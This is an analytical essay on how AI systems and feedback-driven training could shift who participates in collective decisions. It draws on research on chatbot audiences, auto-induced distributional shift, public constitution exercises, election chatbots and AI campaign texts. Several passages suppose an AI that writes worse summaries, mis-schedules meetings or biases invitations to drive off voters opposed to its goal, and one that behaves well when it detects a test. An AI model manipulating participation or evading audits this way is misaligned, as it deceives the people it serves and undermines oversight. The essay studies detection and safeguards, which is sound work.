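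In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examined whether this could happen with political opinions and chatbots. They drew on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. When participants chose again, 71% returned to a system they had preferred before.

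To see how such audiences might affect a system, the researchers trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's from the reverse. They asked both copies 160 survey questions that had not appeared in training and on which the parties differ strongly. The copies chose different answers to 12% of the questions for one type of model, 21% for another and 41% for a third. In all five runs of each type, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average.

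The size of these differences is a poor guide to chatbots in use. Real audiences are much less one-sided, and every simulated Democrat ranked the answers by what Democrats as a group preferred, so there was no disagreement within the party. The size also depended heavily on training strength. With weaker training, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions in both types of model the researchers compared.

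Another test supports the idea that the audience caused the difference. Using a smaller model, the researchers replaced more and more of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The share of questions on which the copies differed fell from 32% with separate audiences to 4% with a shared one. They ran each condition only once, but the steady decline would be hard to explain by chance.

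Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose between four chatbots, each learning from its own users. Small initial differences between the chatbots could grow, because they attracted different users, whose feedback made the chatbots differ more. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it no longer came from a chatbot's own users. Whether the differences grew also depended on how strongly users cared about political fit, and the results of the human experiment were compatible with either outcome. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people would notice the differences that training produced and choose chatbots accordingly.

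### Whose feedback counts?

Even people who use the same system don't contribute equally to what it learns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper by Meta researchers, describes user feedback as sparse and occasionally adversarial. The researchers trained a chatbot partly to produce answers that users would mark with a "Love" reaction, and the trained version received 28% more of these reactions in live tests.

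Such feedback is subject to self-selection bias, which arises when people choose whether to take part. Suppose a chatbot's users are evenly divided between supporters of A and B, and 2% of A's supporters react to an answer but only 1% of B's do. Two-thirds of the reactions then come from A's supporters, although nobody has left. More Love reactions could mean that the chatbot has improved for everyone, or only for the people who tend to react. A developer could find out by asking a random sample of users to rate answers and comparing their ratings with the unprompted reactions.

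Developers have more control over who takes part when they pay people to rate answers. They can set quotas, but, as with an assembly, quotas may not correct for differences between people who accept the work and people who don't. The Meta researchers add that expert raters follow written guidelines, so their judgements may not reflect what everyday users want. That is a reason to compare expert raters with everyday users, but it doesn't show how much their judgements differ.

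Developers can also mistake losing dissatisfied users for an improvement. If 70 of a chatbot's 100 users are satisfied and 15 of the other 30 leave, satisfaction among the remaining users rises from 70% to 82%, although nobody has become happier. Randomly assigning users to two versions doesn't prevent this mistake if the developer counts only those who remain at the end. The developer would need to count everyone assigned, as Jones and colleagues did in Facebook's 2012 experiment.

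### People who stay away because AI is involved

Some people may decline to take part before they have used the system. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each participant read about six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or selecting participants, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to people. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in joining the discussion.

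On the seven-point scale, 47.4% of responses were above the midpoint when people did the task, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The average response was 0.30 points lower with AI (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34). Participants also expected the AI versions to be worse. They were wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which researchers often consider its most promising uses.

The drop was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or thought it could have human qualities. Interest fell by an estimated 0.47 points among people one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and by an estimated 0.13 among those one standard deviation less worried. People's general attitudes to technology made no detectable difference. Of the 761 people who had rejected at least one AI version and were asked why, 45% mentioned distrust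 or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

This could change who joins an assembly. Suppose half the public is wary of AI, both halves are equally interested in a discussion run by people, and the whole drop in interest occurs in the wary half. Wary people would then make up 41% of those interested in a discussion run by AI, instead of 50%. This might not matter much for an assembly on school meals, but it could change the majority in an assembly on how strictly to regulate AI. The organisers might introduce AI only to save money on note-taking and still lose some of the people most likely to favour strict rules.

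The experiment measured what people said they would do, and many who express interest in an assembly never attend one. It also took place in one country in February 2025, and attitudes may change as people get used to AI. Experience may already make some difference. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which people rated discussions run by an AI mediator as highly as those run by people. But those ratings came from people who had taken part, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that such studies often pay or require people to participate, so they can miss those who would have stayed away.

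### When training rewards losing users

In these examples, the system can lose people even if nothing in its training favours losing them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how training can reward such losses. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in its own inputs, such as its mix of users.

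"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if the training method can pick up on this, and pursued if the system actually learns the behaviour. A recommender trained only on whether its latest prediction was right normally has no way to learn that driving someone away would make later predictions easier, so the incentive is present but hidden, meaning not revealed.

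To test what could reveal it, they simulated a news service with several types of user. Users became more likely to return after seeing articles that interested them, and less likely after seeing articles that didn't. Seeing any article also increased a user's interest in its subject. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks.

The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side, in this case 20. Every ten steps, the method replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changed the settings that controlled their learning. A copy could therefore score well because its audience had become easier to predict, and the method would then spread whatever that copy had learned.

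Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations affected who returned. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy gives better evidence of the training method's effect. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training changed their audience more than ordinary ones did.

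Krueger and colleagues also built simpler tests that showed exactly when a system gave up present performance for a later gain. In one, the system had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. Systems trained in the ordinary way kept guessing zero, while those trained with population-based training often learned to guess above 0.5, especially when there were many copies and selection was frequent.

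In another test, an action raised the system's score by half a point in the current round but lowered it by one point in the next. A system that maximises only its present score should always take that action. Yet in three of five runs, Q-learning set to ignore future rewards avoided it 80% to 90% of the time, even without selection between copies. The system's present score depended partly on its previous action, and because it usually repeated its actions, it attributed the previous action's benefits to the current one. Setting a system to ignore future rewards may therefore not be enough to stop it from learning behaviour that raises its later scores.

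The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies between separate environments, so that if one copy drove away difficult users, another would get the easier audience. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests, but it didn't work in the news simulation, and they found no other remedy there.

### Side effect, trained incentive or plan?

Suppose that B's supporters keep leaving an assembly whose members rely on an AI system's summaries. The system might have learned mostly from A's supporters and be bad at explaining B, which would make the departures a side effect. Or the developer might have repeatedly kept whichever version had the highest satisfaction score among remaining members, so training rewarded losing dissatisfied members. Or the system might have predicted that B's supporters would vote for a goal that conflicted with its own, and written worse summaries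 to make them leave. The attendance records could look the same in all three cases.

Experiments could help to tell them apart. The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect, if the others played no part.

| Test | Side effect | Trained incentive | Deliberate plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the system better material about B | Summaries of B improve | Little improvement while losing B's supporters still raises the score | Little improvement while the system still wants them to leave |
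| Retrain without selecting versions by the satisfaction of those who remain | Departures continue | Departures fall | Uncertain, since the plan may have another source |
| Tell the system credibly that members who leave will still vote | No change | No immediate change | The system stops discouraging them |

None of these tests is decisive by itself. Better material would not fix a side effect that arises because one summary has to suit two groups who want different things. Training could also teach a system to respond to information about the voting rules without working out a plan each time. And a system with a plan might behave well during a test if it detected that it was being tested.

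Evidence of a plan would be stronger if the system changed its methods to get the same result. Suppose the organisers wrote the summaries themselves and let the system arrange the meetings instead. If B's supporters had been leaving only as a side effect of poor summaries, that effect should disappear. A system aiming to make them leave might start scheduling sessions at times when they couldn't come. Records of the system's reasoning could also help, although the explanation it gives for its behaviour may not describe the real cause.

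A side effect can also become a trained incentive without anyone intending it. A developer may begin with a system that loses B's supporters only because it explains their case badly. If the developer tests many versions and keeps the one whose remaining members are most satisfied, they may end up keeping the one that loses the most B supporters.

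## Could present AI systems do this?

No AI system is known to have changed who took part in a decision to get an easier goal. A system could do this only if a collective decision shaped its behaviour while it was in use, it could reach the people who decide, and its contact with them changed whether they took part. A system that met all three conditions could steer the decision, but it would not necessarily have a reason to.

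### Public votes on how an AI behaves

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had members of the American public write one instead. In 2023 they recruited 1,002 adults through PureSpectrum, a survey company, to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race because they depended on PureSpectrum's demographic data.

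The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% may want different things from a chatbot.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers wrote 21 more to start the discussion, then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275. They describe no role for AI in recruiting participants or moderating statements.

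To choose among the statements, they used software that sorted participants into two groups by their votes. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. Statements scoring above about 0.72 went into the constitution.

Mobilising more people from one group has little effect under this rule, because doubling a group's size doesn't change the share who agree. But the rule gives a lot of power to a few dissenters in the smaller group. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each received about 140. Suppose 98 came from the larger group, with 90% agreeing, and 42 from the smaller group, with 29 agreeing. The score is 0.90 × 0.69, or 0.62, and the statement fails. If six of the smaller group's 13 dissenters had stayed away, the score would have been 0.90 × 0.81, or just under 0.73, and the statement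 would have passed. Someone trying to arrange this would have to know who would see which statement, and changing who took part could also change how the software grouped people.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. This was an experiment, and Anthropic did not have to use the result in its product, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

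OpenAI's 2025 exercise came closer to changing a product. It concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, and OpenAI acknowledges that this and its other criteria introduced selection bias. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply.

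AI did much of the work after that. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. In one version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept the ones that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher proposed the changes and a model checked them against the reasons participants had written down.

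OpenAI made the final decision in an internal review, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. AI helped to interpret the public's views but did not choose whose views to collect. A biased model could have skewed the result during that interpretation without affecting who took part.

Meta has held discussions instead of surveys. Its 2023 forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University and the consultancy Behavioural Insights Team, involved 1,545 people from several countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the groups as scientific samples. At a second forum on the subject, in October 2024, participants discussed how AI agents should behave towards their users. According to Meta's *Community Forums*, it had 887 participants from India,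 Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

Stanford's lab usually holds such events on its own online platform, where an automated moderator manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet people to contribute. Software like this already has a small influence over participation, since it affects who speaks, though not who attends. The forums did not bind Meta either, but Meta says it uses the findings to inform its product and policy decisions.

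OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. But no developer seems to have held a binding public vote on a deployed model in 2026. So far, developers have run separate exercises in which they collected people's views, closed the collection and then decided what to change. The AI system under discussion played no part in inviting participants.

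Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers are closer to a decision that continues while the system is in use. But nobody has agreed to be bound by the count, and each rating has little effect because it concerns a single answer.

### What assistants told voters

AI assistants already reach many people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people worldwide, so its users probably include many of the people who might sit on a panel about its models. In the United States, about half of adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*.

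Some of these people ask about voting. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports on a workshop early that year at which election officials and AI researchers put voters' questions to five models and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Asked where to vote in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, Google's Gemini replied that no voting precinct existed with the neighbourhood's postcode.

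For the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked how or where to vote to CanIVote.org, a website run by state election officials (OpenAI, 2024). *ChatGPT, ABD seçimlerinde tam not aldı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, puts the total at 1 million people. OpenAI probably counted responses rather than people, so someone who asked twice would be counted twice.

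Democracy Works (2026), a non-profit organisation that collects voting information, announced in May that it would supply this information to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that by 20 October, ahead of the November midterms, ChatGPT was giving users across the United States registration rules, deadlines and voting locations directly in its answers.

Other companies made different choices. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares them but does not test how well they worked. Claude shows a banner directing users to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. Google also directs people to Democracy Works. Meta had published nothing specific about how its assistant handles such questions, although it says it sends election queries on its social networks to government websites.

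Assistants have also become more willing to discuss ballot choices. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time it said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates by criteria he chose.

The published policies describe how assistants answer people who ask. An assistant that waits for a question mostly reaches people who already intend to vote or are considering it. Facebook's reminder appeared to nearly everyone who opened the site, including people who had forgotten there was an election.

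This is one reason a large number of users doesn't imply a large effect. Most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users can't vote in American elections, and most of those who can may never ask ChatGPT how to vote. Some who do ask would have found the same information with a search engine. Suppose the million referrals in 2024 went to a million different people, and each referral raised the person's chance of voting by 0.39 percentage points, as Facebook's reminder with friends' faces did in 2010. The referrals would have added 3,900 votes across the country.

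If a company showed 100 million American adults an unprompted reminder to vote and it raised their turnout by a third of a percentage point, that would add more than 300,000 votes. Nothing technical prevents this, since an assistant can display a banner as easily as a social network can.

### Wrong answers and missed deadlines

An assistant can also keep people from voting by giving them wrong information, without anyone intending it. In October 2026, researchers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with real voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that errors in 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

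Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

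The study measured answers, so it doesn't show how many people acted on them. Suppose a million eligible voters each ask one question, 5.9% get an answer that could mislead them, and one in ten of those people fails to vote as a result. That is 5,900 lost votes. If 55% of the people asking support one party and 45% support the other, the first party loses 590 more votes than the second. This gap would be larger if the errors were concentrated in places where one party is strong, which could happen because election rules differ from state to state.

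### Campaigns that send the AI to the voter

Campaigns use AI to start conversations with voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text people it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The assistant offered to answer questions about Taylor's record before they went to vote. Deseret News (2026) reported that Convos, the company that supplied the assistant, messaged more than 1 million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

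That is about one conversation for every hundred people messaged. A partner at another vendor, Vector Political, says in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5 to 10% of people respond to its texts, and that some of them talk to its software for hours. Vendors have an interest in reporting high figures, and a response may just be a request to stop.

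Taylor won by a large margin, but that isn't evidence that the texts affected the result. The texts do show that an AI can hold individual conversations with voters selected by their likely opinions. In Wisconsin, a campaign group selected the voters and set the aim, and the election result would not affect how the assistant behaved afterwards.

### Does talking to an AI make people vote?

No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured turnout after calls, texts or chats from an AI. The effect could be weak. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, notes that impersonal contact has had little or no effect in most mobilisation experiments, and that a conversation with a computer is impersonal by definition. But the effect could also be strong, because a chatbot imitates conversation, and conversations with canvassers raise turnout. Mann's own experiment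 used a chatbot that predates the current generation of language models, so it is a poor guide to present systems.

The best evidence on whether AI can get people to act comes from petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to get people in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty, and talked to the control group about something non-political. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

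The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Models that combined several techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result matches the distinction between persuasion and mobilisation.

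Voting is harder than signing a petition. Participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended, on the device they were already using, whereas a voter may have to remember the conversation for days and then travel to a polling place. The researchers also paid participants to talk to the AI, and suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to engage at all.

The table shows how much this matters, under the very generous assumption that a conversation raises turnout by as much as it raised petition signing and that people who don't reply are unaffected.

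| Share of people contacted who have a conversation | Effect on those people, in points | Effect per person contacted, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in Wisconsin | 12.8 | 0.13 |
| 1%, as in Wisconsin | 19.7 | 0.20 |
| 5%, the vendor's lower figure | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| 10%, the vendor's higher figure | 19.7 | 1.97 |

At Wisconsin's rate, even these large effects come to less than Facebook's reminder achieved in 2010. An ordinary text message does about as well. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which texts raised turnout by 0.25 points in 2018. The conversation might add to the effect of the text that starts it, but on these figures it would not greatly increase it. An assistant that people already talk to every day has a clear advantage because it doesn't have to get them to reply.

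Two studies included questions about voting after people used an AI voter guide. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024. Half could question a chatbot about one of three referendum proposals, and the other half had the official voter guide that the chatbot drew on. The chatbot group's share of correct answers to difficult questions about their proposal was 13.7 percentage points higher. After the election, their reported turnout in the presidential vote was 2.3 points lower, with a standard error of 1.8, so the result is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about 1.

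BallotBot tested the effect of giving people information, and its chatbot wasn't designed to urge them to vote. The turnout analysis included only 901 participants, and 93% of those with the ordinary guide said they had voted, which left little room for an increase. Because the study compared the chatbot with a guide, it also can't show how either affects someone who would otherwise have had neither.

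Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used an AI guide became more likely to say they intended to vote than people who used their preferred source of information. However, many people who intend to vote end up not voting. The team plans a further test with VoteMate, an assistant that works alongside a voter's actual ballot.

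A proper test would be expensive but not hard to design, since it could follow the Facebook and Acronym experiments. Convos messaged enough people in Wisconsin that the campaign could have run such a test by setting aside a large random holdout group.

### The calls before the New Hampshire primary

The fake Biden calls of January 2024 are the best-known attempt to use AI to keep people from voting. Steve Kramer chose the message and its audience, and AI generated only the voice. The FCC fined Kramer, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He had testified that he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

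Nobody seems to have measured whether the calls lowered turnout. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, but this doesn't show how many people stayed at home. Research on ordinary automated calls suggests a small effect. Kling and Stratmann found that calls encouraging people to vote in the 2014 midterms produced three extra votes for every thousand people called. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* summarises an earlier trial that found no increase in turnout.

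If a discouraging call lowered turnout as much as a reminder call raises it, 10,000 calls would keep about 30 people at home. A false claim that voting now means losing your vote in November could keep more people at home, because it gives them a reason not to vote, while a reminder only prompts them to. But the calls quickly became national news, and many recipients probably learned that they were fake before the polls opened.

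### What would complete the loop

Of the three conditions, only reach clearly holds today. AI assistants talk to a large part of the public every week, and campaigns already use AI to contact chosen voters. Contact from an AI probably changes participation at least a little, because ordinary texts and reminders do, but the experiments with AI have measured petitions, intentions and what people said they did. Collective decisions only partly shape AI behaviour. The public's views have influenced a few principles and some wording, but the developers' staff decided what to accept.

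A developer could bring the conditions together through choices that each look reasonable. Suppose it wants its chatbot to follow the public more closely, so it holds a vote every three months and promises to abide by the majority. Hiring a survey company each time is slow and expensive, so the developer has the chatbot invite its own users to take part. The chatbot would then be recruiting voters for a vote that binds it. It remembers earlier conversations and can often tell which way a person leans.

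A very small bias in the invitations would be enough to influence the vote. In the earlier example, the public is evenly divided, and 4.5% of A's supporters accept an invitation, compared with 4% of B's. A would have a majority about 72% of the time on a panel of 99 members and about 97% of the time on a panel of 1,000, because a larger panel reduces the role of chance but not the bias. If a developer enlarged the panel to make the vote more trustworthy, the chatbot would therefore influence the result more reliably.

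## How could steering through participation be detected or limited?

An outsider who suspected a platform or an AI system of changing who votes would probably look at turnout first, and would probably find nothing. Even someone who knew exactly who had received a reminder, and could compare them with a randomly chosen group who hadn't, would need a great many people. The number in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

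where p₁ and p₂ are the turnout rates without and with the reminder. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If turnout is about 50% and the reminder raises it by 0.39 points, as Facebook's did in 2010, the comparison takes about 258,000 people in each group. An ordinary opinion poll has one or two thousand.

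Steering is harder for outsiders to detect because they usually don't know who received the message. If they compare two groups and only a third of the people in one group were reminded, the difference shrinks to 0.13 points. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so they would need about 2.3 million people in each group.

Even millions of people would not be enough to detect steering if the groups differed for other reasons. In 2024, Trump's 2020 voters returned at a rate four percentage points higher than Biden's, a gap about ten times the effect of the reminder. Nobody could tell from turnout alone whether a platform had caused a third of a point of that gap.

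### Watching the messages

Finding out whether one side receives more reminders is much easier than measuring what the reminders do. Suppose volunteers let researchers record what they see on their screens. If 80% of A's supporters see a reminder and only 20% of B's do, a dozen volunteers on each side would usually be enough to reveal the difference. If the figures were 60% and 50%, it would take nearly 400 on each side, and if they were 52% and 50%, almost 10,000.

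A skew that is hard to detect this way also has little effect. If each side has a million users, showing the reminder to 52% of one side and 50% of the other adds 20,000 contacts, or about 78 votes at the 2010 rate. Researchers would also need to record the volunteers' browsers and settings, since those could explain a difference, as in Epstein's study of Google.

A chatbot is harder to monitor than a banner because it can mention the vote to everyone and still encourage some people more warmly than others. Researchers would have to judge the tone of thousands of conversations. Volunteers could pose as supporters of each side and ask the chatbot standard questions, but a capable system might detect the test and treat both sides equally while it lasted.

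### What an auditor would need

An auditor with access to the platform's records could learn more. The most useful evidence is a log of who received which message, official records of who voted, and a random holdout group on each side.

| Evidence available | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contact logs and users' likely opinions | Whether one side received more messages, or different ones | Whether the messages changed turnout |
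| The same, matched to voting records | Whether people who received messages voted more often | Whether they would have voted anyway |
| The same, with random holdout groups on both sides | How much the messages changed turnout on each side | Most of the effect on friends |

If the group that receives the message is very large, as it was in Facebook's experiments, a holdout group of about 129,000 people, rather than 258,000, would be enough to detect an effect of 0.39 points. To detect a gap of 0.39 points between the message's effects on the two sides, the auditor would need a holdout group of about 258,000 on each side.

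These numbers include only people whose voting records the auditor can find. In 2010, researchers matched about one Facebook user in ten to a voting record, and at that rate a holdout of 129,000 would require 1.3 million users. If that many people didn't get the reminder, about 5,000 fewer would vote. Giving them a plain notice from the election authority instead would prevent most of that loss. The auditor would then learn whether the AI's messages raised turnout more than the plain notice did, and for which side, which is what matters for steering.

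The platform has the logs and, in the United States, election officials have the voting records. A university, statistics office or other independent body could match the two under codes instead of names and publish only totals, so neither side would need to see the other's records. The independent body should also draw the holdout groups, since the platform could choose people who seldom vote. If an AI sends the messages, separate software that the AI cannot alter should write the logs.

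This kind of audit has two main weaknesses. It covers only the channels the auditor knows about, so it could miss a system that sends fair reminders but discourages people in conversation. It also usually finishes after the vote, because officials need time to compile the records. By then an AI might already have adopted the winning goal.

### The same notice for everyone

The simplest safeguard against one-sided reminders is to send everyone the same notice at the same time. Suppose a reminder raises turnout by a third of a percentage point and 52% of a platform's users favour A over B. If the platform reminds all of them, A gains about 130 net votes per million people reminded. If it reminds only the people it believes favour A, and 80% of them actually do, A gains about 2,000 per million.

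Equal notice cannot remove the remaining advantage, because the audience may lean one way and people may respond differently to the same message. It also leaves the choice of message open, so an AI that had tested 50 versions could send everyone the one that worked best on A's supporters. Someone with no interest in the result should therefore write the text and set the time, and ordinary software should deliver it. An AI assistant would also have to apply equal notice in conversation, for example by giving the same approved answer to anyone who asks about the vote. This would make it less helpful to someone who needs detailed advice about registering.

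### Weighting the answers

When a consultation or a pool of raters has too few people from some group, organisers can give each answer from that group more weight. The usual weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the participants.

Suppose 500 young and 500 old people can take part in a consultation about option A. Opinion is evenly divided overall, but the young lean towards A and the old lean against it.

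| | Young for A | Young against | Old for A | Old against | A's share, unweighted | A's share, weighted by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone entitled to take part | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Participants without reminders | 60 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Participants when only A's supporters get reminders | 75 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 52.2% | 55.3% |

In the second row, 20% of the young and 40% of the old take part. Weighting counts each young person as 1.5 and each old person as 0.75, which gives the right answer. In the third row, reminders bring in a quarter more of A's supporters in both age groups. Weighting by age cannot correct this, because it gives the additional people the same weight as everyone else their age. It moves the result further from the truth, because the shortage of young people had been offsetting part of A's advantage.

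Weighting by something closer to opinion, such as how people voted in the last election, would usually help more. But correcting the imbalance completely would require knowing how many people in the whole population favour A, which would make the consultation unnecessary.

Large weights also create an opportunity for steering. If only 20 of 300 participants were young, each would count as much as 14 old ones, and the result would be only about as precise as an unweighted count of 75 people. A system with access to the weights could change the result by encouraging or discouraging a few young participants. Weighting is also unsuitable for public elections, where most people would consider unequal votes worse than unequal turnout.

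### Getting nearly everyone to take part

If almost everyone votes, few people are left to mobilise. With turnout at 50% on both sides, an actor who got all of A's supporters to vote could win with the backing of just over a third of the electorate. At 91%, the level that Australian states reached under compulsory voting, A would need about 47.6%. No reminder comes close to getting every supporter to vote in either case. But even a small push should have less effect at 91% turnout, perhaps a third as much as at 50%, because fewer people are undecided about whether to vote.

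The threat of a fine for not voting also makes it harder to keep people at home. It doesn't stop someone from giving voters a false date or polling place, though people who vote regularly might notice the error sooner.

Compulsory voting takes away the freedom to abstain, which some people use to reject all the options or the vote itself. A blank ballot preserves part of that freedom. The state also has to keep an accurate register, consider excuses and collect fines. Introducing compulsory voting may also change results, as it did in Australia, so the parties are unlikely to see it as a neutral precaution.

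Forcing people to spend several weekends in an assembly would demand much more of them, closer to jury service. For surveys and ratings, a developer can get some of the benefit without compulsion by choosing a small random sample and working hard to reach everyone in it. If 90% of the sample reply and 52% of them favour A, then between 46.8% and 56.8% of the whole sample favour A, whatever the others think. If only 5.8% reply, as with the invitations to Climate Assembly UK, the replies alone leave almost any level of support possible. A sample of 1,000 with a 90% response rate is therefore better protected against steering than a million volunteered ratings.

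### Recruiting without the AI

For an assembly or panel, the most direct protection is to keep the AI and its developer away from recruitment. An independent organisation would draw the addresses, send invitations with fixed wording and keep the members' names and contact details to itself. The people who arrange travel and attendance would not know members' answers to opinion questions.

Replacements need the same care. The organisers could draw a numbered list of substitutes at the same time as the panel and publish the rule for using it, so that nobody chooses a replacement after learning who has left. Before each member votes, they should also check how that member was recruited. The Irish recruiter worked for an outside firm, so a recruiter's independence from the organisers is not enough.

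Publishing how many people accepted and attended in each group would let outsiders look for signs of steering, but they could still miss a bias large enough to matter. Suppose organisers send 30,000 invitations, and 4.5% of A's supporters and 4% of B's accept, as in the earlier examples. Nobody knows the opinions of most people who decline, so a checker would have to compare the volunteers' opinions with an independent survey of the public. Even if the survey were perfectly accurate, the comparison would detect the bias only about 57% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 51,000 invitations.

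Independent recruitment also can't stop people from asking a chatbot whether to accept. Someone who receives an invitation letter might show it to the assistant on their phone and ask if it is genuine, how much time it will take and whether it is worth the trouble. If that assistant takes its goal from the panel, it has a chance to influence recruitment without seeing the invitation list. Recruiters could telephone a random sample of people who declined and ask why, which might reveal a pattern if enough of them were willing to answer.

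### Requiring a wider margin

A small bias matters less if a proposal needs more than a bare majority. With the same acceptance rates and an evenly divided public, A's 97% chance of winning on a panel of 1,000 would fall to about 10% if it needed 55% of the votes.

The higher threshold of 55% also blocks some proposals that most people want. If 54% of the public supported A and recruitment were perfectly fair, A would still fail roughly three times in four. The threshold also helps anyone who wants to keep things as they are. If 57% of the public supports A, but 4.5% of B's supporters accept an invitation and only 4% of A's do, A's average share of the panel falls to about 54%, which is too little to pass. An AI that wanted to keep its present goal would benefit from this rule, because it would only have to shrink the majority for change below 55% rather than overturn it. A higher threshold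 therefore gives the most protection when the present arrangement is safe and the change would be hard to reverse.

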